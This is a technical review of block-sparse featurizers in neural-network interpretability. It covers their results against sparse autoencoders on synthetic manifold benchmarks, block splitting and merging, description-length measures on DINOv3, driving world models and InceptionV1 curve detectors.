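The fairest comparison is with the grouped atoms, since an ungrouped atom cannot represent a curved shape. Against grouped atoms, the BSF's lead on independent shapes falls from 0.41 to 0.12. The lead grows again when shapes co-occur, because the grouping methods can merge two shapes that often appear together. The BSF doesn't need a grouping step, and its score stays the same.

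The autoencoder's budget may also have been too large. Jerpelea and Ananthram matched the number of active coordinates, which gave the autoencoder 12 active atoms, but four shapes span only about seven dimensions on average. Bhalla and colleagues found on similar data that too large a budget encourages dilution.

### Why 0.77 and not 0.93?

Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap in the BSF's score:

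- **Choice of settings.** Fel and colleagues report each featurizer at its best configuration from a sweep over b, G and k. For the Vanilla design, this was b = 4, G = 256 and k = 4, so its blocks had one more dimension than any shape needs. Jerpelea and Ananthram fixed b at 3.
- **Luck.** Results for individual shapes vary between training runs, so picking the best of many runs tends to raise the score.
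- **Design.** Jerpelea and Ananthram tested only the Grassmannian BSF, and their version omits the learned scale γ.

The missing γ probably matters little. If a three-dimensional block matches its shape exactly, it still picks up part of the other three shapes in the activation, because the encoder reuses the decoder's directions. Each of those shapes has a squared length of 1 on average, and a random three-dimensional subspace captures 3/128 of it. The total error is 9/128, or 0.07, which gives an R² of 0.93. The best possible γ improves this by less than 0.01.

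The same calculation shows that correctly matched blocks would have scored about 0.93 even without γ, so an average of 0.77 means that many shapes had no correctly matched block. No experiment has varied the differences one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them made training less successful.

### Stability across training runs

Sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds often learn different atoms. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) studied this across several models, layers and types of autoencoder. The atoms that reappeared in every run carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The atoms that did not reappear were individually unimportant, but together they lay in low-dimensional subspaces that did reappear. The paper concludes that different runs often learn different directions within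 the same subspace.

Bhalla and colleagues saw something similar when they compared different types of autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B. The autoencoders' atoms matched poorly in direction, but the autoencoders agreed closely on how points were arranged along a given manifold. Both results suggest that blocks might be more stable than atoms, because a block does not depend on the choice of directions within its subspace.

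Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) on the same synthetic data with different seeds. Most blocks in one run had a clear counterpart in another. For segments, spheres, helices and tori, a single block almost always recovered each shape well. The BSFs recovered other shapes, including circles, disks and Swiss rolls, in some runs but not in others.

They also counted how many blocks each shape needed to reach an R² of 0.8. The count was one, two, or more than eight, and they treated more than eight as a failure. Every shape needed only one block in at least one of the ten runs, so none is inherently impossible for a BSF to capture. The results were much the same when shapes co-occurred.

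### One shape split over two blocks

Where a shape needed two blocks, each block covered different axes of the shape, whereas the atoms that tile a circle cover different regions of it. For example, one block might hold two dimensions of a helix and the other block the third. The blocks' subspaces were nearly perpendicular, and the sum of their contributions reproduced the shape.

A researcher who looks for split concepts by comparing directions, as Engels and colleagues did with atoms, would therefore miss these pairs. Each block is also misleading on its own. If one block holds only the circular part of a helix and another holds its height, the first looks like a complete cyclic concept.

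Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Around the third epoch (pass through the data), both blocks began to respond to the same shape, and the overlap between their subspaces rose to about twice that of random pairs. The overlap then fell until the blocks were almost perpendicular. Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that both blocks first learn the shape's strongest axes, and that training each block on the activations for which it is selected then reinforces the differences between them. In their account, once the blocks cover different parts of the shape, training does not tend to remove either.

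They acknowledge that this account is incomplete. Two perpendicular blocks reconstruct the shape best when both are active, but with k = 4 and four shapes present, a second block for one shape takes the place of a block for another. The pairs were active together more often than chance would predict, but still not very often. Removing the auxiliary loss or changing k gradually during training made no significant difference.

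Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 did not prevent splitting either, even though 128 would have allowed exactly one block per shape. Raising k made splitting worse. With k = 8, twice the number of shapes present, every shape was split. This is a serious problem for real networks, where the right k is unknown. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs with k = 64 on DINOv3 and another vision model, CLIP, they found that most features were split among several blocks.

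### Tournament Top-K

To reduce splitting, Jerpelea and Ananthram changed the rule that selects blocks. Their rule, Tournament Top-K, prevents two blocks with overlapping subspaces from being active together. It measures overlap with Ω, which compares only the directions each block uses.

1. Rank the blocks by norm and accept the first.
2. Take the next block and compare it with those already accepted. If its overlap with one of them is above 0.1, skip it and record a win for the accepted block. Otherwise, accept it.
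3. Repeat step 2 until k blocks have been accepted.
4. If the overlap between two blocks ever rises above 0.5, the one with more wins becomes the permanent winner. From then on, whenever the two compete, keep the winner and exclude the loser, even if the loser has the larger norm.

Suppose k = 2 and three blocks have norms 5, 4 and 3. The ordinary rule selects the first two. If those two overlap by 0.2, the tournament skips the second, credits the first with a win, and accepts the third as long as it overlaps little with the first.

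The rule needs two thresholds because many blocks that overlap early in training later settle on different shapes. At an overlap of 0.1, only about a third of the pairs are splitting a shape, so permanently removing blocks at that point would eliminate many useful ones. Temporary exclusion separates the two cases. If both blocks respond to the same shape, each wins some of the time and must then reconstruct the whole shape alone, so their subspaces become more alike until the overlap passes 0.5. If the blocks respond to different shapes, they drift apart and stop competing. The tournament begins only after about 16 epochs, so that blocks have time to specialize.

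On the dataset with co-occurring shapes, the rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. (The BSF's average R² is also 0.77, but that is a different measure.) The gain is large, but the thresholds came from watching blocks train on the same kind of data. Random maps also keep the true subspaces nearly perpendicular, so a large overlap is nearly always a mistake. In a real network, related concepts may share directions, and the rule would then stop a featurizer from representing both in the same activation.

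### Several features merged in one block

The opposite failure is merging unrelated features into one block. In tests by Jerpelea and Ananthram, a single block held up to three unrelated line segments. With b = 3, this reconstructs the data as well as giving each segment its own block, as long as the segments seldom occur together.

The benchmark can give segments good scores even when one block has merged several of them. It scores each shape only on activations that contain it, and in those, each of the other 127 shapes has a 3/127 chance of being present. If a block holds segments A, B and C, its contribution to an activation with A usually contains only A. B or C occasionally appears too, which adds an average error of 6/127, so A's R² falls only to about 0.95.

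Some measures developed for sparse autoencoders would be more sensitive. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes an F1 score that compares the activity of each learned unit with the presence of its best-matching feature. F1 combines the share of the unit's activity that is correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the unit detects. The block with A, B and C would detect every occurrence of A, but only about a third of its activity would be due to A, so its F1 would be about 0.5. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also measures the fraction of units that track a feature no other unit tracks, which could help reveal splitting, where two blocks match the same shape.

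### Mixed block sizes

Merging would be less of a problem if segments had one-dimensional blocks and curved shapes had larger ones. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried this with 128 blocks of one dimension, 38 of two and 90 of three, which is about two blocks of the right size for each shape. They tested four selection rules to see whether training would match shapes to blocks.

- **Largest norm.** The three-dimensional blocks won too often. Most segments ended up in them, and the featurizer failed to recover the curved shapes.
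- **Norm divided by $\sqrt{b}$.** This had the opposite effect and favoured the one-dimensional blocks.
- **Norm minus a charge proportional to b.** This also failed, although they could adjust the size of the charge.
- **A learned threshold with a penalty on activity.** Replacing the top-k rule altogether did not help either.

The first two failures follow from how the norm depends on b. Before training, a block with three random directions captures three times as much of an activation's squared length as a block with one, so its norm is about 1.7 times as large. Dividing by $\sqrt{b}$ removes this initial advantage but later puts larger blocks at a disadvantage. A curved shape and a segment both have a typical length of 1, but after the division, the curved shape's three-direction block scores only 0.58, while the segment's one-direction block scores 1.

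A correct assignment would have had a lower loss than an ordinary BSF, but training couldn't reach it. Once a shape had settled in a block during the first epochs, moving it to another block would have raised the loss for a long time before lowering it.

### Block crosscoders

A crosscoder is a featurizer trained on two networks at once, to find which concepts they share. Jerpelea and Ananthram built a version with blocks. It receives the activations $x^A$ and $x^B$ that networks A and B produce for the same input, and computes one code for both:

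$$z = \Pi_k(x^A E^A + x^B E^B).$$

Each network has its own encoder, $E^A$ or $E^B$, and its own decoder, and $\Pi_k$ selects blocks as in an ordinary BSF. A block that matters to both decoders is supposed to represent a shared concept.

One test of the block-sparse crosscoder used synthetic data with 64 shapes common to both networks and 32 exclusive to each. The crosscoder often put a shape exclusive to A in the same block as an unrelated shape exclusive to B. With three coordinates per block (b = 3), for example, A's decoder could use one coordinate for a segment while B's decoder used the other two for a circle. An ordinary crosscoder has much less room for this error because each unit has a single coefficient, which two concepts could share only if they always occurred together at the same strength. The error is particularly harmful when comparing networks because it makes two concepts,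 each exclusive to one network, look like one shared concept.

Their remedy, taken from earlier work on crosscoders, reserves some blocks for each network and lets only the rest affect both. This made the collisions much rarer on the synthetic data.

The crosscoder was then applied to DINOv3 and CLIP, with 4,096 shared blocks and 2,048 reserved for each model. It explained 71% of the variance for DINOv3 and 66% for CLIP. It recovered 82% of the blocks that separately trained BSFs found in DINOv3, mostly in the part reserved for DINOv3, but only 53% of those found in CLIP, mostly in the shared part. CLIP's visual concepts may be largely a subset of DINOv3's, or CLIP's activations may be harder to decompose. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

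### Known subspaces of many sizes

Dalili and Mahdavi tested SASA on features with more dimensions than the shapes in the manifold benchmark. Their simplest test used a circle, a sphere and a helix in 64 dimensions with 5% noise. A single block responded across each whole shape, while sparse autoencoders assigned atoms to local regions.

SASA was also tested in the experiment where TopK fragmented 16-dimensional features when its budget was tight. Each activation contained four features. With four active blocks of 16 dimensions, SASA used an average of 1.0 blocks per feature for features with up to 12 dimensions and 1.2 for those with 16. With eight-dimensional blocks, it used about two for the 12- and 16-dimensional features, the minimum possible.

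These counts measure how many blocks are needed to contain a feature's subspace, not how many are active when the feature is present. A feature with a count of one could therefore still activate other blocks. The TopK counts are a different measure because they depend on what the atoms contribute.

Blocks look less favourable when judged by the explained variance within each feature's subspace, shown below for the tighter budget of 32 active coordinates.

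| Feature dimension | TopK autoencoder | SASA, b = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 91.6% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 96.0% |
| 8 | 96.7% | 97.6% |
| 12 | 94.3% | 84.1% |
| 16 | 47.1% | 83.0% |

SASA did much better on 16-dimensional features and slightly better on those that exactly filled a block, but TopK did better on the rest. SASA's performance probably dropped at 12 dimensions because each feature needs two blocks, but only four blocks can be active for four features. The tight sparsity limit that fragments features in a sparse autoencoder is therefore also a problem for blocks when a feature doesn't fit in one.

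The test of the nuclear-norm penalty used 128 blocks of ten dimensions each. The penalty lowered total explained variance only from 98.3% to 97.2%, but blocks matched to one-dimensional features still used about four dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi take the result as evidence that blocks adapt to their features. However, even with the penalty, the rank of a block's map from input to contribution can greatly overstate the dimension of the feature it represents.

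### Data that match the method's assumptions

The manifold benchmark follows the additive model on which block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) are based. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that every type of sparse autoencoder makes assumptions about how concepts are arranged, and works well only when the data satisfy them. On this view, BSFs outperform the other methods largely because the benchmark's data fit the assumptions BSFs make.

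The success is still informative, because training can fail even on data that match a method's assumptions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested single-direction features using sums drawn from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and gave the autoencoders the correct number of atoms and the correct average number active. Three common types explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. TopK recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data. Block-sparse featurizers face a similar learning problem, and their scores show that training can find most of the right subspaces, which the theory had not established.

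The manifold benchmark is much less crowded than the synthetic data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, with about two feature dimensions for each dimension of the space instead of 32. It also has no noise, and all its shapes are equally common and equally large. Real networks may represent far more concepts, and a block has less to learn from when a concept is rare or weak. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku spans about six dimensions, twice as many as any shape in the benchmark. A high score on the benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on a real network.

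The failures are stronger evidence than the successes. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw splitting even with the right k, enough blocks, no noise and independent shapes, so none of the usual complications can explain it. Real activations could be easier in some way the benchmark leaves out, but there is no obvious reason to expect this.

More realistic synthetic data exist for features that are single directions. *SynthSAEBench* includes a model with 16,384 known features, some arranged in hierarchies and many correlated. A version with curved features could test whether blocks separate a concept, such as trees, from its subtypes, such as willows. The manifold benchmark cannot test this because its shapes have no hierarchical relationships.

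## Description length and dimension measured on real activations

On DINOv3 activations, R² rose with b, G and k, so ranking featurizers by R² would favour the largest one. Fel and colleagues therefore measured how many bits it takes to describe an activation as accurately as a practical task requires.

### How accurate a reconstruction has to be

To find the required accuracy, Fel and colleagues rounded every entry of DINOv3's activations to the nearest multiple of a step size, which they increased over 13 levels. They passed the rounded activations to linear probes trained on the original ones. One probe classified images, one labelled the regions of an image, and one estimated depth. A depth estimate counted as correct for a pixel if it was within 25% of the true value.

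Classification and region labelling hardly suffered until R² fell to about 0.8, but depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. These values serve as a fidelity floor, the minimum R² a featurizer should reach. The floor allows coarse rounding. If the entries are roughly normally distributed with a typical size of 1, an R² of 0.8 corresponds to rounding in steps of about 1.5, which turns nearly every entry into −1.5, 0 or 1.5.

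A featurizer with an R² of 0.8 may still do more harm than rounding. Rounding errors scatter over all 768 entries and largely cancel in a probe's weighted sum. But a featurizer can lose a rare concept completely, which barely changes R² but ruins any task that depends on that concept. A more direct test would run the featurizers' reconstructions through the same fixed probes.

### Counting the bits

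The description length treats a featurizer as a compression scheme. A sender transmits an activation to a receiver, and the cost has four terms:

$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{L(D)}{N}.$$

- **Support.** The first term is the cost of naming the k active blocks out of G.
- **Code.** The second is the cost of the coordinates within those blocks. If block $g$ is active on a fraction $p_g$ of inputs, and its code then has variances $\sigma_{g1}^2, \dots, \sigma_{gb}^2$ along its principal axes, the average cost is $\sum_g p_g \sum_j \tfrac12\log_2(1+\sigma_{gj}^2/\delta)$.
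- **Residual.** The third is the cost of the remainder $r = x - \hat{x}$. The formula is the same, with the variances of the remainder along its own $d$ principal axes.
- **Dictionary.** The fourth is the cost of the blocks themselves, shared among $N$ activations. It comes to $\frac{Gb(d-b)}{2N}\log_2 N$.

The tolerance $\delta$ is the squared error allowed along each axis. At the 0.8 floor, it is 20% of a reference variance that is the same for every featurizer. With $\delta = 0.2$, an active block whose code has variances of 3, 1 and 0.2 takes 2, 1.3 and 0.5 bits for its three coordinates. The dictionary term is small by comparison. For 4,096 blocks with b = 3 and d = 768, it adds little more than one bit per activation when spread over 100 million activations.

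Increasing the block size b lengthens the code, because each active block has more coordinates, but shortens the description of the residual. Unlike R², the total description length can therefore be best at a moderate block size.

The textbook formula for the number of bits needed to encode a coordinate is $\tfrac12\log_2(\sigma^2/\delta)$, or zero if the variance $\sigma^2$ is below $\delta$. Fel and colleagues added 1 inside the logarithm because this makes the best block size more stable as $\delta$ changes. But if the residual is exactly at the 20% tolerance along all 768 axes, the textbook formula gives zero bits and the smoothed one gives 384. The smoothed count therefore keeps falling as accuracy improves beyond the fidelity floor, although the floor was supposed to mark the point where more accuracy stops mattering.

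### The sweep on DINOv3

The sweep covered 288 featurizers, with block sizes from 1 to 32, 4,096 to 32,768 total blocks, and 8 to 64 active blocks. Fel and colleagues left out combinations with more than 160,000 directions or more than 400 active coordinates.

Description length was lowest with blocks of 2 to 4 dimensions in the Grassmannian design and 1 to 3 in the Vanilla design, so single directions did best in some settings. The Group Lasso design tolerated the largest blocks, but its residual took more bits to encode. The pattern was similar at tolerances of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Because the minima were shallow and the grid was coarse, the paper treats the advantage of moderate blocks as reliable, but not any particular value of b.

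The difference between the first two designs matters when judging the size of this advantage. The Vanilla design has the more realistic baseline of the two, because its separate encoder makes it closer to an ordinary sparse autoencoder at b = 1. Its best block size was also the closest to 1. Fel and colleagues suggest that a free decoder can already spread a concept's structure over several atoms.

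They also applied the count to mixtures of factor analyzers, which have long descriptions because they give every region some responsibility for an activation. Keeping only the most responsible region made the descriptions much shorter and had little effect on R².

### Equal numbers of directions and coefficients

In the plots behind these results, G and k stay fixed while b grows. At G = 4,096 and k = 16, moving from b = 1 to b = 3 triples the number of directions from 4,096 to 12,288 and the number of active coefficients from 16 to 48. The support term doesn't change, because identifying 16 units out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits regardless of b. The entire saving is therefore the bits saved by a smaller residual minus the bits needed for the extra coefficients.

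A sparse autoencoder with more atoms would also leave a smaller residual, so the plots don't isolate the benefit of grouping directions into blocks. They do show that a larger featurizer can be worth its extra coefficients when the number of units stays the same.

Fel and colleagues base their argument for grouping on a different comparison, with an autoencoder that has the same totals as the three-dimensional blocks. It would have 12,288 atoms, 48 of them active. Naming the 48 active atoms takes about 449 bits, roughly 300 more than naming the 16 blocks, because one block label stands for three atoms.

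Their grid includes settings that could test this argument. The four settings below all have 32,768 directions and 64 active coefficients.

| Block size b | Blocks G | Active blocks k | Support cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,768 | 64 | 664 |
| 2 | 16,384 | 32 | 330 |
| 4 | 8,192 | 16 | 164 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 8 | 81 |

Fel and colleagues trained featurizers at all four settings but did not compare their total description lengths. The support lengths suggest that blocks with b = 4 would have a shorter total description than single atoms, because their support takes 500 fewer bits to encode. If these blocks explain 80% of the variance, encoding their residual takes at most 384 bits, assuming that the reference variance is the average variance per entry. Single atoms could then match the blocks' total only if their coefficients also took fewer bits, even if they reconstructed the activations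 perfectly.

Blocks would therefore probably give shorter descriptions at equal totals, but largely because the bits for the support are counted as if every combination of units were equally likely. In practice, some atoms are active far more often than others, and atoms that represent the same concept may often be active together. A sender who knew these patterns could give common combinations shorter labels. In the extreme case, where atoms are always active in fixed groups of four, naming the groups would take 164 bits, the same as for blocks. Single atoms therefore need between zero and 500 more bits than blocks for the support, depending on how predictable their combinations are.

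Grouping directions at random would also save the full 500 bits. Evidence that a featurizer has found good groups must therefore come from the residual, which should grow much less with learned blocks than with arbitrary ones. A fairer comparison would hold both totals fixed, estimate the probabilities of real combinations, and include random groups as a baseline.

### How many dimensions a block uses

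The description length selects one block size $b$ for the whole featurizer. Fel and colleagues also measured how many of its $b$ dimensions each block uses. For each block, they computed the covariance matrix of its codes over all the inputs where it is active. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_b$ of this matrix are the variances along the block's principal axes. Two statistics convert these eigenvalues into a number of dimensions.

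The stable rank of a matrix $A$ is $\lVert A\rVert_F^2 / \lVert A\rVert_2^2$, the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them. If $A$ contains the codes themselves, with their average subtracted, this equals

$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_b}{\lambda_1}.$$

The effective rank uses the share of the variance on each axis, $q_j = \lambda_j / \sum_i \lambda_i$, and is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

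$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j q_j \ln q_j\Big).$$

The stable rank and the effective rank both equal 1 when all the variation lies along one axis and b when it is spread evenly across b axes. Many weak axes together can raise the effective rank a great deal, but they raise the stable rank less because it measures the total variation relative to the strongest axis.

The mean stable rank levelled off at about 3, even when blocks had 16 dimensions. Fel and colleagues conclude that DINOv3's concepts typically have two to four dimensions, and suggest that this may be because visual tasks are spatial.

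By contrast, the effective rank of the same blocks at b = 16 was 60–66% of the block size, or about 10 dimensions, in the Vanilla and Grassmannian designs. In the Group Lasso design it was only 17%, or fewer than 3 dimensions. All three designs were applied to DINOv3, so these figures depend on the featurizer as well as on the network.

The stable rank also depends on which matrix it describes. The main text of *Structuring Sparsity* refers to the code, but its appendix refers to the covariance of the code. Using the covariance matrix as $A$ squares every eigenvalue, so the statistic becomes $\sum_j \lambda_j^2/\lambda_1^2$ and weak axes count for much less. The two versions agree in simple cases but not in others, as these examples with b = 16 show.

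| Variances along the 16 axes | Stable rank of codes | Stable rank of covariance | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Three equal, the rest zero | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/16 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Three of 1, thirteen of 0.15 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 10.5 |

The reported stable rank near 3 and effective rank near 10 rule out blocks that use three dimensions and leave the rest empty. If the stable rank was computed from the codes, the combination resembles the steadily declining variances in the third row, where no number of dimensions stands out. If it was computed from the covariance, the combination could come from three strong axes and many weak ones, as in the fourth row, which would support the claim much better. Publishing the eigenvalues would show which pattern is present.

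### A plateau without a preferred dimension

We can extend the third row to other block sizes by assuming that the variance along axis $j$ is always $1/j$, so that a larger block only adds weaker and weaker axes.

| Block size b | Stable rank of codes | Effective rank | Share of block used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 94% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 87% |
| 8 | 2.7 | 6.1 | 77% |
| 16 | 3.4 | 10.6 | 66% |

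This pattern has no built-in dimension, yet at b = 16 it gives a stable rank of about 3 and uses two-thirds of the block, similar to the measured values. Its stable rank never levels off, but it grows by only about 0.7 with each doubling of b, which is hard to distinguish from a plateau over a limited range.

The limits on the grid also make it harder to compare block sizes. Each design has 16 combinations of the number of blocks G and the number of active blocks k for block sizes b up to 4, but only four for b = 16, where G is at most 8,192 and k is at most 16. If the averages cover the whole grid, the values for large blocks come from a different mix of settings than those for small ones.

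Declining variances are expected with this method, because a block reduces squared error most by capturing the directions with the most variance. Selection by norm can then exaggerate the contrast between axes, since the inputs with the longest codes tend to lie far out along the strongest axis.

A suitable control would be to train the same featurizer on random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as DINOv3's activations. These vectors contain no concepts, though their geometry can also differ greatly from that of the activations. If the blocks trained on them also had a stable rank near 3, that value would reflect the overall covariance and not the dimension of DINOv3's concepts. A second control would be to use synthetic concepts with one, three and eight dimensions and check whether the stable rank of 16-dimensional blocks tracks those dimensions. It might not, because Dalili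 and Mahdavi's blocks greatly overstated the dimension of one-dimensional features.

Even an accurate measurement of a block's rank may not give the dimension of a concept, because the block may not match one. The blocks in which Jerpelea and Ananthram found three unrelated line segments could have a rank near 3 without containing any three-dimensional concept. A concept that training has split over two blocks would appear to have fewer dimensions than it does.

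The stable rank can also differ from both the span and the intrinsic dimension of a concept. Consider the closed curve

$$\left(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \tfrac12\cos 2t,\ \tfrac12\sin 2t,\ \tfrac13\cos 3t,\ \tfrac13\sin 3t\right).$$

One number locates a point on the curve, but the curve spans six dimensions and its codes have a stable rank of 2.7. In the Vanilla design, the variances of the codes may also differ from those of the contributions.

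Fel and colleagues present the preferred block size and the stable rank as evidence of the same fact. The two aren't independent evidence, because the code term of the description length uses the same eigenvalues as the ranks. The figure of three also doesn't hold for every kind of model. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* reports a mean stable rank of about 5.3 at the same block size.

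### Coding costs in driving world models

Driving world models predict how a road scene will develop and plan the car's path through it. *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) compared featurizers on three such models, DriveLaW, DriveWAM and SimWAM, at three layers each.

The comparison matched the total number of directions but not the number of active coefficients. The sparse autoencoders had 4,096 atoms, and the BSFs had 1,024 blocks of four directions each (b = 4). Each featurizer could use 64 atoms or blocks per token, so an autoencoder could have 64 active coefficients and a BSF 256. With the larger of two training sets, the average R² was 0.68 for a TopK autoencoder with signed codes, 0.75 for the Vanilla BSF and 0.74 for the Grassmannian BSF. The fourfold difference in active coefficients could explain the BSFs'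 higher R².

Tao and colleagues chose a block size of b = 4 using a description length modelled on that of Fel and colleagues. They tested block sizes of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on one middle layer of each model, always with 1,024 blocks and 64 active. A block size of 4 gave the shortest description for all three models at all four tolerances, from 1% to 20%. It also did so in 216 further comparisons, which varied the description length assigned to the dictionary, the number of tokens sharing it and the treatment of noise.

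This is good evidence that the gains from blocks of 8 or more dimensions don't justify their larger size in these settings. It doesn't show whether 4 is better than 1, 2 or 3, because 4 was the smallest size tested. The number of active coefficients also grew with b. At b = 32 it reached 2,048, the number of entries in a DriveLaW activation, so the active blocks could in principle reconstruct any such activation.

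Reconstruction didn't always improve with size in these tests. On DriveLaW, R² peaked at b = 16, and raising the number of blocks above 1,024 improved none of the reconstruction measures in any of the models. These featurizers trained for only 2,400 steps on 800 scenes, so the larger ones may have had too little training. R² therefore won't necessarily rise steadily elsewhere as it did on DINOv3, and a peak in R² may reflect how well a featurizer was trained rather than which block size is right.

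### Blocks that extend over neighbouring patches

Tao and colleagues also designed spatialBSF for things such as roads that cover many image patches. It changes the Vanilla design in two main ways. The decoder can use learned weights to add a block's contribution to neighbouring patches as well as its own. The featurizer then makes a second pass, in which it projects the reconstruction error back onto the blocks, corrects their codes and selects the active blocks again.

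In tests with the smaller training set, removing the second pass lowered R² from 0.67 to 0.60, while removing the contributions to neighbours hardly changed it. Those contributions did help single blocks mark out roads, raising the F1 score from 0.58 to 0.65. With the larger training set, spatialBSF had an average R² of 0.755, slightly above the Vanilla design's 0.751.

The second pass makes the codes harder to interpret. After training on the larger set, the first pass alone had an average R² of −1.09, far worse than guessing the average activation, and the second pass raised it to 0.76. The final contributions can also be large and partly cancel one another, so the norm of such a block doesn't measure its share of the activation. For example, removing one block associated with roads changed SimWAM's activations by 2.5 times their original length.

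A variant of spatialBSF addresses the problem of mixed block sizes, which Jerpelea and Ananthram could not solve. It keeps one, two or four coordinates of each selected block and learns a separate scale and offset for each option, so that short codes are not at a disadvantage against long ones. On synthetic data without noise, about 18% of tokens used at least two sizes at once, but Tao and colleagues did not test whether these sizes matched the dimensions of the underlying shapes. On the driving models, the variant reconstructed slightly less well than fixed blocks of four.

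### Agreement with labelled road scenes

A short description length doesn't show that a block corresponds to anything in the scene, so Tao and colleagues automatically labelled 300 camera frames using maps and object detectors, and defined eleven tests. Seven concern relations and states, such as whether one car is ahead of another, and use the complete reconstruction. The other four use the single atom or block whose activity best identifies cars, large vehicles, roads or traffic lights.

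On these four, with the larger training set, the average F1 was 0.24 for the signed TopK autoencoder, 0.33 for both the Vanilla and the Grassmannian BSF, and 0.35 for spatialBSF. A Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size so that its first atoms have to reconstruct the activation on their own, scored 0.34 with at most a quarter as many active coefficients as the BSFs. Changing the training objective for single directions thus closed most of the gap between the signed TopK autoencoder and spatialBSF, even though the Matryoshka autoencoder's R² was slightly lower than that of the signed TopK one. The differences among the better methods are small, and they come from one training run per setting and 66 validation frames.

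The labels also helped select blocks for interventions. Tao and colleagues took 16 simulated collisions in which the planned path was at fault and searched for an edit to one or two blocks that would prevent each one. In 11 cases, the chosen edit prevented an at-fault collision in all three runs with different random noise. In six of these, the car also passed every other driving check in all three runs.

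These successes are selective, because the search used the same scenes as the test. Some edits were very large, and one added a change ten times as long as the original activations. Three random directions within the same car-associated block failed to prevent the collision in that case, so the direction mattered. Removing a road-associated block prevented another collision, but one of three random rotations of the block's contribution also prevented it, so it is less clear that the information about roads was responsible.

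## Blocks checked against known visual variables

Tao and colleagues could not control what varied in their road scenes. A researcher who draws or renders the images can change one variable at a time, such as the angle of a curve or the position of the sun, and record how a block responds.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, contains a well-known family of neurons that respond to curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) measured how ten of these neurons, all in one early layer, respond to artificial curves with many orientations and radii. Each neuron responds most strongly at one orientation, and its response falls off on either side in a bell shape. Orientation covers the full 360°, because a curve rotated by 180° bends the opposite way. The ten neurons cover most of this range but leave a few gaps.

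In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer. Some atoms closely matched the known neurons, and others filled several of the gaps in orientation between them. One neuron that responds to curves at two very different orientations split mainly into three atoms, two of which each respond to a single orientation. Like the neurons, each atom covers its own range of orientations.

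Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF on InceptionV1 with b = 16. One block was active at every orientation, and they conclude that the neurons and atoms give a fragmented view of a single continuous feature. The block's activity at every orientation is weak evidence for this, because any block that contained several of the curve directions would do the same. Training also put these directions into one block without labels, which is stronger evidence.

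As the orientation θ goes from 0° to 360°, the block's contribution traces a closed curve. Fel and colleagues split this curve into harmonics:

$$m(\theta) = \bar m + \sum_{\omega} \left(A_\omega \cos \omega\theta + B_\omega \sin \omega\theta\right),$$

where $\bar m$ is the average contribution and $A_\omega$ and $B_\omega$ are fixed vectors. During one full turn, harmonic $\omega$ goes around a loop in its own plane $\omega$ times. The first harmonic distinguishes all orientations, the second is the same for an arch and a bowl, and the third repeats every 120°. The table shows the percentage of the variation in each harmonic.

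| | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 | ω = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Block's contribution | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Block's contribution, noise control | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Any closed curve can be decomposed this way, so Fel and colleagues checked whether noise could explain the higher harmonics. They kept the first harmonic of the network's response, replaced the rest with random noise of equal variance, and passed the result through the same block. Each higher harmonic then held 0.04% of the variation, the amount expected by chance. The block's real second harmonic is about 470 times as large.

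This control shows that the higher harmonics come from the network. The raw response, which does not involve the block, also suggests this. Because the block is active at every orientation, its contribution is a fixed linear function of the activation and so cannot create harmonics that the activation lacks.

A family of separate, narrow detectors fits the harmonics as well as one continuous feature does, so the control doesn't show that the block is one concept. Suppose every detector has the same bell-shaped response with a standard deviation of $s$ radians. The variation in harmonic $\omega$ is then proportional to $e^{-s^2\omega^2}$, whatever orientations the detectors prefer. A standard deviation of 20° gives the first four harmonics shares of 43, 30, 16 and 7%, close to those of the raw response.

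The harmonics could also belong to different concepts that vary together in the test images. A straight line looks the same after half a turn, so a feature for line orientation would contribute only to even harmonics. Rotating a drawn curve also rotates its tangent lines, so features for curve orientation and line orientation would change together. If testing the block on straight lines at different orientations moved its code only within the plane of the second harmonic, that would be evidence that the plane represents a separate concept.

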